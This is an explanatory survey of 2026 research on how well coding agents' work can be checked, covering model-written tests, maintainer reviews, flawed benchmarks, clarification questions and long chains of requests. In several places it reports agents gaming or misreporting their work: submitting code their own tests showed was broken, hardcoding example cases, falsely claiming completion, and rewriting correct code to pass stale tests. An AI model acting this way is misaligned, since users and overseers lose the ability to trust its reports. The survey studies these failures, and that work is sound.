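Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined eight models judging answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the models. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict made almost no difference on those problems. On a set of difficult science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, majority voting improved results by as much as 4.8 percentage points.

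### Tests an agent writes for its own code

*VerifierBench* (2026), in which models had to write programs to check other code, gives an example of an agent's misreading of a task carrying over into its tests. One model treated a missing optional setting as empty, although the documentation specified a default value. Its tests that the checker accepted valid solutions all supplied the setting explicitly, so neither they nor more tests of the same kind could have exposed the error.

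Cuadron and Gupta found that passing such tests barely predicted whether a submission was correct. Their agents ran tests, either their own or the project's, before 97% of submissions. Submissions whose last tests passed still failed the hidden tests for their request 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Agents also submitted work despite evidence that it was wrong. In at least 43 of 300 wrong submissions from earlier runs, the agent's own output had shown a failure in a test that the submission later failed in grading.

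*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review, describes an experiment with older models. Among patches that passed model-written tests, 22% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33% of GPT-4o's failed the hidden tests. The review adds that once an agent has revised a patch to pass a test, passing that test is no longer independent evidence that the patch works.

Model-written tests can also reject correct code. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) uses the term "solution bias" for tests that accept only one way of writing the solution when the request allows several. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests from the request alone, without any code to copy mistakes from. The developers' own correct code passed only 30% to 56% of these test suites. The suites caught 13% to 84% of wrong implementations, depending on the model, but that comparison covered only 7 to 20 projects per model.

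Still, a generated test can help an agent find a fault even if passing it doesn't prove the repair is correct. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes an agent fixing Sphinx, a documentation tool. Its first patch changed an unrelated part of the code. A generated test then showed exactly how the output was malformed, which led the agent to the right file. The final patch passed the official tests, although it kept the unnecessary first edit.

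This fits what Cuadron and Gupta found when they gave two models accurate verdicts from an outside check. Each time a model's work failed, they told it so without saying why. The models had fixed 30% of their mistakes after the first message and 54% to 59% after eight, with little improvement beyond the fourth. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rejections without a reason. False alarms did little harm. When the researchers rejected correct work at random, it still passed after about 98% of the unnecessary repair rounds.

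### Training agents to write better tests

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, tried to make a model better at catching its own mistakes. Asking it to audit its work had little effect, as 78% to 85% of the audits led to no change in the code. Running each new test both with and without the patch worked better. A test that passes both times has not detected the original bug, so it can't show whether the patch fixed it. A search based on this comparison solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 46.8% for eight ordinary attempts, and took about half as many steps.

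They then trained the model, which is fairly small at 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), in two stages. It first learned to imitate successful and varied attempts at 230 issues. In the second stage, which used reinforcement learning, it made six attempts at each issue, writing a patch and a test each time. For each patch, the training software created altered versions, for instance by changing a boundary value or reversing a condition. It then used the benchmark's own tests to find out which of these versions, and which of the other five patches, were wrong.

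The model earned most of its reward for a correct patch and some for a test that caught these wrong versions. It lost reward if its test accepted one of its own wrong patches or rejected a correct one. Credit went to the individual comparisons within a test, called assertions. Assertions that caught the same fault shared the credit, so the model gained more by catching a fault that its other assertions had missed. Its typical test contained no assertions before training and 11 afterwards.

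The table gives the results on 270 issues kept out of training. The last two rows come from a fixed set of patches that every version of the model judged.

| | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 31.9% | 35.2% | 43.0% |
| Pass@8 | 46.7% | 51.1% | 60.7% |
| Issues where the patch chosen from eight was right | 33.5% | 38.5% | 50.5% |
| Right patches accepted | 68% | 72% | 80% |
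| Wrong patches accepted | 30% | 27% | 12.6% |

Reinforcement learning also raised the precision of the model's tests from 26.8% to 41.7%. Most of the patches they accepted were still wrong, even though the false acceptance rate was 12.6%. The precision formula suggests this is because only about one patch in ten in the collection was right. If half had been right, the same acceptance rates would give a precision of 86%. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the patches were right to begin with.

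Better testing seems to have caused part of the improvement. When the original model still wrote the patches and only the tests came from the trained model, the share of issues solved rose from 31.9% to 36.5%. Rewarding only correct patches during reinforcement learning raised pass@1 to 39.6% but left precision at 28.5%.

The training carried over only partly to unfamiliar mistakes. The model's tests rejected 91% of wrong patches made with the kinds of alteration used in training, but only 74% of those that other models had produced naturally. On DeepSWE, a harder benchmark with 113 tasks, pass@8 was zero before and after training, meaning that none of the eight attempts at any task was correct. The tests became more accurate there too, but this could not raise the score because there were no correct patches to select.

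The method also needs reliable hidden tests for every training issue. Mohsin and colleagues had these tests because they used bugs that developers had already fixed, but a new feature judged only by a maintainer has no such tests.

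## Passing tests and being acceptable

Most of the experiments above counted a change as right if it passed hidden tests. Maintainers also expect a change to follow the project's conventions, leave unrelated code alone and make sense to the next person who edits it. Tests check little of this, so an agent can pass them all and still produce a change that no maintainer would merge.

### What maintainers reject

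In March 2026, METR published a study of how often this happens. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests that agents had written for three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), Sphinx and pytest (a testing tool). The pull requests covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. Of these pull requests, 265 had passed the hidden tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to find out whether the tests were rejecting good work.

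The maintainers reviewed each change on GitHub, much as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or an agent had written it. They either accepted it or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason. They were told to overlook missing tests, which these projects normally require, because the agents' prompts hadn't properly asked for any.

Maintainers can also reject good work, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had already merged. The reviewers accepted only 68% of them. They rated the average human fix as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that many of these rejections were over small remaining problems. METR treated 68% as the best score anyone could expect and divided the agents' acceptance rates by it. If reviewers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 50%.

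After this adjustment, acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, compared with 35 points without it. These gaps imply that the maintainers accepted about two in five of the changes that had passed the tests, or nearly three in five after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the changes that pass.

The adjustment gives the true share of acceptable changes only if reviewers never approve a bad one. If they approved one bad change in ten, the true share would be about half, not the adjusted three in five. The comparison also favours the human fixes, because reviewers may have recognised them and because human contributors usually revise their work after comments before a project merges it.

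The maintainers rejected changes that had passed the tests for three main reasons: the change didn't fix the reported problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was long-winded or ignored the project's standards. The first two are false acceptances by the tests, but the tests weren't written to detect poor quality.

The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its passing changes hadn't solved the problem. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on many tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed, but maintainers rejected those changes for poor quality, so its approval rate was barely higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in quality, while GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models on that measure.

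METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do, because each agent had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas a person would normally get to respond. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. The tasks were small, with human fixes averaging about 17 changed lines, and the reviewers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks on old versions of the code.

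METR found weak evidence that the gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance rates was widening. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster, but this difference fell to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. In scikit-learn, the trend went the other way.

Telling reviewers to overlook missing tests probably helped the agents a lot. In August 2025, METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from its trial of how AI affects developers' speed, all drawn from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the hidden tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its changes, four of which had passed the hidden tests, and judged none ready to merge. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three of them had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar faults.

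These faults were about as common in the changes that passed the hidden tests as in those that failed, but only four changes passed, which is too few for a firm comparison. One extra instruction might fix any one of these faults, but every change had at least three of the five kinds METR looked for. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a change that had passed, about a third of the time the original maintainers spent on a typical task. An agent's change can therefore save work even if nobody would merge it as it stands.

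### Tests that reject good work

Tests also reject changes that a maintainer would accept. This seemed rare in METR's March study. The 31 failed changes covered 27 tasks, and the maintainers found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid fix. But OpenAI examined the same benchmark and found so many unfair tests that it stopped using the benchmark.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% of the tasks had flaws that made them extremely hard or impossible, even for a perfect programmer.

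In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail that the request never mentioned. One task was to improve the diagrams drawn by pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the human author happened to choose. A solution that does the same job with a differently named function fails before any test of its behaviour runs.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the request left out. For example, a pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, but the benchmark's request described only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

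The two studies conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI deliberately examined tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are likely to be most common. METR's failed changes came from just three projects. A change that fails an unfair test can also deserve rejection for some other reason. METR's maintainers, who turned down a third of the merged human fixes, probably rejected some working changes over style.

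The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%. But models did solve some of these tasks, apparently because they had seen the answers. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the request didn't explicitly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that this setting had probably appeared in a later version of the software.

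OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. Each could reproduce parts of some tasks or their human solutions from memory, because the projects are public and this material had ended up in the models' training data. Unfair tests make the problem worse, because a model that has memorized the human solution can supply a name that a programmer who hasn't seen it could only guess. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks.

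OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July, after the audit it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. Software engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

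Many of the faults were the same as before: tests were too strict, or requests omitted something the tests required. Some requests also pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. Other tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete change could pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. The best models had scored 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, those models must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark, and those passes are hard to interpret.

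OpenAI attributes much of the trouble to where the tests came from. A pull request's author writes tests to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers, so the tests were never meant to pass every acceptable solution.

A benchmark can avoid some unfair rejections by telling the agent which names to use. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, compared five benchmarks and found that two of the three new-feature benchmarks usually do this. This makes the tests fairer, but the agent no longer has to make those design choices. Shayanfar and colleagues also found that when Claude Opus 4.6 passed, its changes tended to be larger than the human solutions on one feature benchmark and smaller on another. A maintainer would care about the size of a change, but a pass rate doesn't measure it.

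### Asking whether a maintainer would merge it

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark called FrontierCode to grade acceptability directly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers created tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task.

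The maintainer writes a list of criteria for each task. Some are blockers, which a change must meet to be merged. These can concern correctness, speed or the extent of the change. The rest cover matters such as style and readability. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, it earns points for each criterion it meets.

Ordinary tests do as much of the grading as possible. A language model adjusts them to match the names the agent chose, so that a solution is not rejected over a name, and they then run as usual. Tests the agent writes must fail on the old code. Other checks limit which files the agent may touch and how many lines it may change. A model grades qualities such as readability against the maintainer's written instructions.

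The maintainers also test their own criteria by writing a lazy or incorrect solution to see whether it passes, and a valid but unusual one to see whether it fails. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false acceptances than on SWE-Bench Pro.

One of the benchmark's examples shows how working code can be unacceptable. The task was to route every warning in a C++ program through a new function. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function only for the first line and printed the rest directly to the program's error output. Users would see the same text, but if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would move. This counts as a blocker under the criteria, and no test of the program's current output could catch it. When the benchmark came out in June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on the full set and 13.4%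 on the 50 hardest tasks.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) describes a harder version. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, meaning unstated requirements that an agent could infer from the request and the code. For example, if a user reports a bug in one place and similar code has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

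A thoroughness criterion resembles the SymPy tests, which also penalised models for something the request hadn't mentioned. The difference is whether a careful contributor could have worked it out, and Cognition relies on people who know the project to judge that. It also checks the reference solutions, and in 80% of tasks the reference solution now differs from the one the project originally merged. In one case, an agent auditing the tasks found a security hole in the merged code.

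Models' scores differ more under the stricter standard. The eight models that Cognition compares scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on version 1.1, and between 17.7% and 45.5% on version 2.0. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on both versions and dropped about 9 points, while Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%.

In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2. The share of its changes that were mergeable must have been at least that high, because a change that clears every blocker can still lose points for style. Even so, up to about half of its attempts may have contained a fault serious enough to stop a merge.

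Maintainers don't read these individual changes, so the benchmark predicts their decisions instead of recording them. Cuadron and Gupta found that models are poor at judging whether code is right, although grading one written criterion is probably easier than judging a whole change. Lu and colleagues had no plans to publish the tasks, because models might then train on them, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to check the criteria. The research group Epoch AI marks SWE-bench Verified as "Flawed" in its list of benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* carries the label "Not enough info".

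### Asking whether a client would accept it

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) had people do all of the grading. They collected 240 freelance projects, mostly by paying freelancers for samples of past work. Each project includes the client's brief, any files that came with it and the professional's finished product. The projects cover fields such as architecture, product design, game development and data analysis, and half took the professional more than 11.5 hours.

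An evaluator studies the brief and compares the agent's work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if its work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's does and a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They switched to a single overall judgement with a written explanation.

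Their evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, but that doesn't mean they were more consistent than METR's maintainers. The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on only 2.5% of projects, and evaluators can easily agree when nearly all the work is bad. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would agree about 95% of the time. Evaluators may find it harder to agree now that more of the work is close to acceptable.

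By November 2026 the best score was 41.3%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.2. Its strongest recent rivals, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each scored about 21% in Anthropic's table. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is strong evidence that agents can improve quickly at work that only a person can judge, as well as at tasks with automatic checks.

The index is less informative about software. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end development, the part of a program that users don't see, because their evaluators couldn't easily assess it in a web browser. They also excluded projects that required talking to someone or whose quality takes time to show, and each brief had to contain everything needed to do the job. The index therefore tests whether agents can meet a standard that is hard to write down, but not how they handle delayed feedback or unclear requests. Even with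 those exclusions, the best agent still fails on almost three projects in five.

In a more demanding comparison, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### When the request leaves something out

Many real requests leave out something important, and a good colleague would notice and ask. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents do this. A model rewrote the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified as short summaries, leaving out details such as error messages and code samples. Agents worked from the full issue, from the summary alone, or from the summary with a chance to ask questions. A second model played the user and could answer only from the full issue.

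Asking helped every model, raising the number of tasks solved by as much as 74% compared with working from the summary alone. When its instructions required it to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many tasks from the summaries as it did from the full issues. For Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, the figure was 54%.

However, the agents almost never asked questions unprompted. Vijayvargiya and colleagues then gave them a random mix of full issues and summaries, and varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions. The table shows how often three of the models made each kind of mistake.

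| Model | Instruction | Didn't ask when details were missing | Asked when nothing was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | You may ask if anything is unclear | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Asking is critical to success | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | You may ask if anything is unclear | 81% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Asking is critical to success | 10% | 36% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Either | 100% | 0% |

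Qwen 3 Coder is about as good as Claude Sonnet 4 at solving the full issues, but it never asked a question here. Skill at writing code evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will notice missing information. Stronger encouragement made Claude Sonnet 3.5 ask more often in both situations, so some of its extra questions wasted the user's time.

The useful questions were specific and concerned how the software should behave. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked roughly four questions per task, mostly about things they couldn't find there. When its instructions required it to ask, Qwen 3 Coder averaged six questions, some of which it could have answered by reading the code. When Claude Sonnet 4 worked from the summaries alone, without asking questions, it explored so widely and tried so many solutions that Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran it on only 100 tasks to limit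 the cost.

These models are all from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date. The summaries were also vaguer than many real requests, and a simulated user may be more cooperative than a busy person. On the other hand, the issues came from a benchmark that OpenAI later found models had memorized. Vijayvargiya and colleagues saw Qwen 3 Coder fill gaps in a summary from its own knowledge. Such knowledge probably made guessing look more successful than it would be on a private project.

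### Working to the examples

A clear request doesn't solve the problem if the agent works mainly from the examples that come with it. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) gave coding agents 25 jobs that involved building or improving other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. In 20 of the jobs, the coding agent received a full written requirement and two example cases. It could submit versions and get scores and comments on those examples. The researchers then ran the final version on six unseen cases, which also tested parts of the requirement that the examples didn't cover.

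The best of the five models averaged 19.1 out of 100 when building an agent from scratch and 31.6 when adding features to an existing one. Scores on the examples predicted these results very poorly. Eleven of the agents built from scratch finished with at least 90 on their examples but averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. One had its two example cases written directly into its code.

More examples didn't reliably help. In a smaller trial on two jobs, Wang and colleagues found that providing two examples instead of none raised scores by about 30 points. Increasing the number from two to four made no difference on one job and cut the score by more than half on the other. Feedback had limited effect. In eight of the ten jobs where DeepSeek-V4-Pro added features, the feedback named a requirement that the model's work violated, and the final version still violated it.

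Some of the code looked complete but did little when it ran. Of the 33 attempts at adding features that produced a final version, 28 left some of the requested features missing, unused or only partly working. One documentation tool left four of its five required kinds of output empty in every unseen case and reported the run as complete. Reading the code did not help to spot such failures. A model reviewed the source code of all the agents built from scratch. Excluding the weakest builder's agents, those that scored zero in use averaged 44.2 in the review, and the others averaged 45.8.

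The coding agents' own reports were more reliable than the software, but still not dependable. Wang and colleagues compared 61 final reports with the records of the work and found nine that falsely claimed completion. None of the reports that admitted partial failure was wrong. Users can therefore trust an agent's admission of failure more than its claim of success.

These jobs were unusually demanding, since the software had to direct a language model whose output varies from run to run. The five models were also weaker than the best available by late 2026, and results varied a lot between attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 33, 33 and 90 on three attempts at one job. The researchers found the failures by running cases the models had not seen. A customer with only the two examples could have seen a score above 90 and accepted the work.

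## Errors found late or never

A customer who accepts faulty software usually asks for another feature, which the agent then builds on top of the fault. Carlini's and Sumner's agents seldom built on faults for long, because their tests exposed most failures quickly. Several 2026 benchmarks measure what happens without such tests by giving agents a series of requests on the same code.

### Twenty requests in a row

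Cuadron and Gupta, who work at Amazon, built the largest of these benchmarks, BOBA-bench, from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. They looked for runs of consecutive commits that changed both a project's code and its tests. They turned a run into a request only if the new tests failed before the developers' change and passed after it. A Claude model then described the required behaviour, using the tests and the developers' notes but not their code. Models from three companies compared each description with its tests. If any model rejected it, two of the three rewrote it until all three accepted the same text.

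There are 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests each. The developers' own code must pass every hidden test at every step. A typical chain comes with about 11,500 words of descriptions and nearly doubles the size of the project.

The agent receives the first description and the project's code. It edits files, runs any tests it chooses and submits its work. The grader then runs the hidden tests for every request so far and records the result, but doesn't tell the agent. The next request opens a new conversation on the code as the agent left it. The agent doesn't know that it is working through a chain, and it can learn about its earlier work only from the code and the version history. The chain continues through all 20 requests, even if the program has stopped working.

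A silent miss is a failed request that the agent reports as done and that nothing flags. Every failed request in a chain is a silent miss by design.

The main score counts a chain as complete if the final code passes all the hidden tests. The ten models completed between 39% and 67% of chains, averaging 51%. Mistakes that an agent repairs along the way don't lower this score. A stricter score requires the code for every request to work when submitted and nothing to break afterwards, and only 39% of attempts met it. The table shows five of the models.

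| Model | Chains complete at the end | Chains with no mistake at any point | Requests completed within chains | Chains where working behaviour broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 84.0% | 22.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 75.2% | 35.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 73.9% | 30.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 68.8% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

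The same models complete about 95% of requests when the existing code is known to be correct, but only 66% to 84% within the chains. Requests fail three to seven times as often in a chain mostly because of how they are graded. A request counts as complete only if the agent has also fixed every earlier failure, so one unrepaired mistake can fail all the requests after it. The agents made a new mistake on 8.6% of requests. On another 18.3%, they made no new mistake, but an old one was still there.

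The harness doesn't seem to be the problem. Cuadron and Gupta used a very simple one, then tested four of the models with Codex and two other harnesses on 58 of the chains. None of the four completed more chains with any of these than with the simple harness.

### How small failure rates add up

If an agent fails 5% of requests and the failures are independent, its chance of getting 20 right in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. That is close to the measured 39%.

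The calculation also works for individual models. Cuadron and Gupta estimated how often each model made its first mistake, counting only requests that it reached with everything still working. The rate was about 3% per request for Claude Opus 5.5 and 6% for Claude Opus 4.8. At the rates before rounding, 57% of 20-request chains should be free of mistakes for Opus 5.5 and 29% for Opus 4.8. The actual figures on first attempts were 56% and 28%. The prediction was within three percentage points of the actual figure for all ten models.

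Small differences in reliability matter a great deal over a long series of requests. In a series of 20, cutting the failure rate per request from 6% to 3% raises the share of flawless series from 29% to 54%. To get 90% of these series right, an agent could fail only about one request in 190. A model that gets 97% of single requests right would look excellent on an ordinary benchmark, but if that rate held for 100 requests, only about 5% of such series would be flawless.

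This arithmetic doesn't account for repairs after the first mistake. A high chance of making a mistake somewhere in the chain wouldn't matter much if agents usually noticed and fixed their mistakes. Agents did fully repair about a fifth of the broken chains, which is why 51% of chains were fully working at the end but only 39% had no mistakes along the way. However, only 27% of the tests that failed at some point ever passed again, usually within a request or two.

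New mistakes also became more likely as unresolved failures accumulated. On average, the models failed 6.5% of requests when no earlier request was still failing, 11.7% when one was, 17.6% when two were, and 26% when three or more were.

### Bad code or hidden mistakes?

These figures don't prove that one mistake causes the next, because a difficult project could produce both. Later requests might also be harder because the agent's earlier code works but is hard to build on. Cuadron and Gupta tested these explanations separately.

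In one experiment on the quality of agents' code, each agent retried every request until its code passed the hidden tests and was therefore known to be correct. The agent then attempted the next request both on this code and on the code that human developers had written. Across eleven models, the success rate was on average one percentage point lower on the agent's own code, and never more than 3.6 points lower. By this measure, agents' code is nearly as good to build on as human code once someone has verified it.

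This result covers only projects where the agent eventually got every request right. For each model, that excludes 40 to 64 of the 140 projects, and agents may well write worse code on those.

To test how a mistake affects the next request, the researchers let five models continue after a silent miss. They counted only failures of the next request's own tests, so the earlier mistake wasn't counted twice. The models failed 22% to 30% of requests that followed a silent miss, compared with 4% to 17% of those that followed a verified success.

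Part of this increase occurs because hard requests tend to come together. The researchers therefore gave three of the models the same requests again, this time on the developers' code.

| Model | Failed on the developers' code | Failed after its own silent miss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% |

Claude Fable 5's difference could be due to chance, but the other two are too large for that. Together, the experiments suggest that an agent fails about twice as often when it builds on a mistake. The gap appeared even when the next request involved different code from the failed one, though those samples were small. It isn't clear why a mistake would cause failures in parts of the program it doesn't touch.

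### Why agents miss their mistakes

The most common kind of mistake was breaking something that had worked before, which was the first failure in 44% of the chains that went wrong. The agent had usually built the broken behaviour itself, typically about three requests earlier. In 38.5% of first failures, the new feature worked and only older behaviour broke, so someone who tested only the new feature would have accepted the change.

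Cuadron and Gupta trace one case in Cleo, a library for building command-line programs. Request 8 was to add three decorators, which are labels that a programmer puts above a function to change how the program treats it. A single label was enough to turn the function into a command. Request 9 was to let programmers combine the labels. GPT-5.6 sensibly searched the project's history for behaviour it should preserve. The latest saved change, which was the model's own work on request 8, had added the decorators, so the model concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It rewrote two of the labels so that they worked only in combination, saw the visible tests pass, and submitted. Two of the hidden tests from request 8 failed and were still failing at the end of the chain.

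A saved test for request 8 would have caught this. BOBA-bench instructs agents not to modify tests, so its projects don't gain tests as they grow, unlike well-run projects. When the researchers left the tests for earlier requests in the project, two models succeeded on the next request 4 to 5 percentage points more often.

Remembering the earlier work may help even more. Claude Fable 5 got every request right on 66% of chains in earlier runs that kept one conversation for the whole chain, and on 36% when each request started a new conversation. GPT-5.6's figures were 44% and 33%. This comparison is rough because the two sets of runs also differed in other ways.

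The second cause of misses was leaving out part of the description, which accounted for 14% of all failures. The third was code that did the wrong thing (11%) or that the program never reached (7%).

The fourth cause was that the agents trusted their own tests, which explains why they didn't notice the other three. Fifty-nine percent of the silent misses came after a clean test run. In one case, Claude Fable 5 was working on lkml, a library that reads and writes a data-modelling language, when two of the project's visible tests failed. These tests were out of date because an earlier request had deliberately changed the format they checked. The agent noted that the failures were unrelated to its task, but it changed the correct code to satisfy the old tests and reported that everything passed.

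The percentages for the second and third causes are rough because a model sorted the 4,787 failures by cause, and in an earlier trial two models agreed on the label only 55% of the time. A second model ran the code for the failures that the first had blamed on the benchmark or left unsorted. It confirmed that in 795 of them, about a sixth of all failures, a hidden test was stricter than the description or contradicted it. Chain completion would presumably be somewhat higher without those tests.

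### What one message recovers

A user who tries out a new feature can often tell that something is wrong without knowing why. Cuadron and Gupta tested how much it would help to tell the agent only that something was wrong. They reran the chains of requests, and whenever a hidden test was failing after one of the first 19 requests, they gave the agent one chance to make repairs before the next request. It did this in a new conversation, where it was given the description of the request it had just worked on and a message saying that external verification had failed.

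This raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. GLM-5.3 gained 22 points and GPT-5.6 gained one, and for seven of the ten models the gain was too large to be explained by chance. However, the repairs also added 3 to 9 points to the share of chains in which working behaviour broke at some point, probably because an agent in a new conversation first has to work out what the code is supposed to do.

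A successful repair seems to undo the harm a mistake does to later work. In the earlier single-conversation runs, five models failed 3% to 12% of the requests that followed a successful repair, about the same as after verified work, and 23% to 31% of those that followed an unsuccessful one. The mistakes that agents manage to repair may be milder, which would exaggerate this difference.

Agents repair far more of their errors when they are told which tests failed. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 17% of its misses after a bare message that something was wrong, and 45% when given the names of the failing tests. GPT-6.1 repaired 13% and 37%. Four bare messages in a row still did worse than naming the tests once if the agents didn't remember writing the code, whereas about three had matched it when they did. Naming the tests also led the agents to change more code, and about 12% of those repairs broke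 something that worked, compared with 5% to 7% after the bare message.

People also report problems that don't exist. Working in one conversation per chain, GPT-5.6 completed 60 of 100 chains when every verdict was correct, 58 when one in ten of its correct submissions was rejected, 47 when half were, and 44 with no feedback. GPT-6 Astra's results followed the same pattern. Occasional false alarms therefore do little harm, but they do more to an agent that doesn't remember the work. Claude Opus 5.5, which started a new conversation for each repair, fell from 76 chains to 71 when one in ten correct submissions was rejected and to 67 when half were, no better than the 69 it completed with no feedback.

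In all these experiments, the first warning came before the agent started the next request. A user's bug report may come months later, when the agent has built much more on the mistake and repairs are probably harder. Cuadron and Gupta advise users to try each feature before asking for the next one, and to describe what they saw.

### How far BOBA-bench's results apply

All the projects are in Python, and many are small. The median had only 424 lines of code at the start of its first chain, and a large commercial system has more places where a mistake can go unnoticed. The 20 requests also don't all depend on one another. About 73% of the later ones use something that an earlier request introduced, and the longest run of dependent requests in a typical chain is six.

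Models wrote and checked the descriptions, and no person has yet reviewed them. The models had seen the hidden tests, so they may have overlooked gaps that would confuse a programmer who hadn't seen them. The tests check only what the developers chose to test, not whether the result is readable or is what a user wanted.

Some models had also seen the projects in training. When given the start of a passage from the developers' code, Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced the rest almost word for word 19% of the time. It did no better on the projects it had memorized, although the sample was too small to rule out a moderate advantage.

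### Requirements that arrive in stages

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these limits. Its benchmark, FeatureLoop, has 61 human-reviewed tasks from 34 projects in five programming languages. Each task develops one feature over two to eight stages, and the agent keeps its code and conversation between stages.

In one task on Excalidraw, a drawing program, the user first asks for a menu that creates connected shapes, and later asks for the connecting lines to follow when someone drags a shape. If a line stays in its old position, the user can report it. This report is a correction, unlike the first two messages, which add requirements. An agent can get up to two corrections per stage.

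Twelve models attempted each task under three conditions. On average, they completed 40.3% of the tasks when they received all the requirements at the start, 51.6% when the requirements arrived in stages, and 64.1% when they also received corrections. GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 59.0%, 68.9% and 72.1%. Corrections also raised the average number of tokens per run by 47%.

Feng and colleagues compared two ways of delivering the same work, and a series of requests helped. Dividing a large job into stages gives the agent more sessions in which to do it, each with a narrower goal. This doesn't contradict the very poor results on chains in BOBA-bench, because Cuadron and Gupta compared one request with twenty, not two ways of delivering the same work.

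*SWE-EVO* (2025) also shows that agents struggle with large changes delivered in one go. Its tasks can combine several pull requests from a project's release. On average, a task requires changes to 21 files and has 793 tests for behaviour that already works. Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-5 solved 21% of these tasks, compared with 65% on SWE-bench Verified. The size of the gap is uncertain because SWE-EVO has only 48 tasks and GPT-5 is now well behind the best models.

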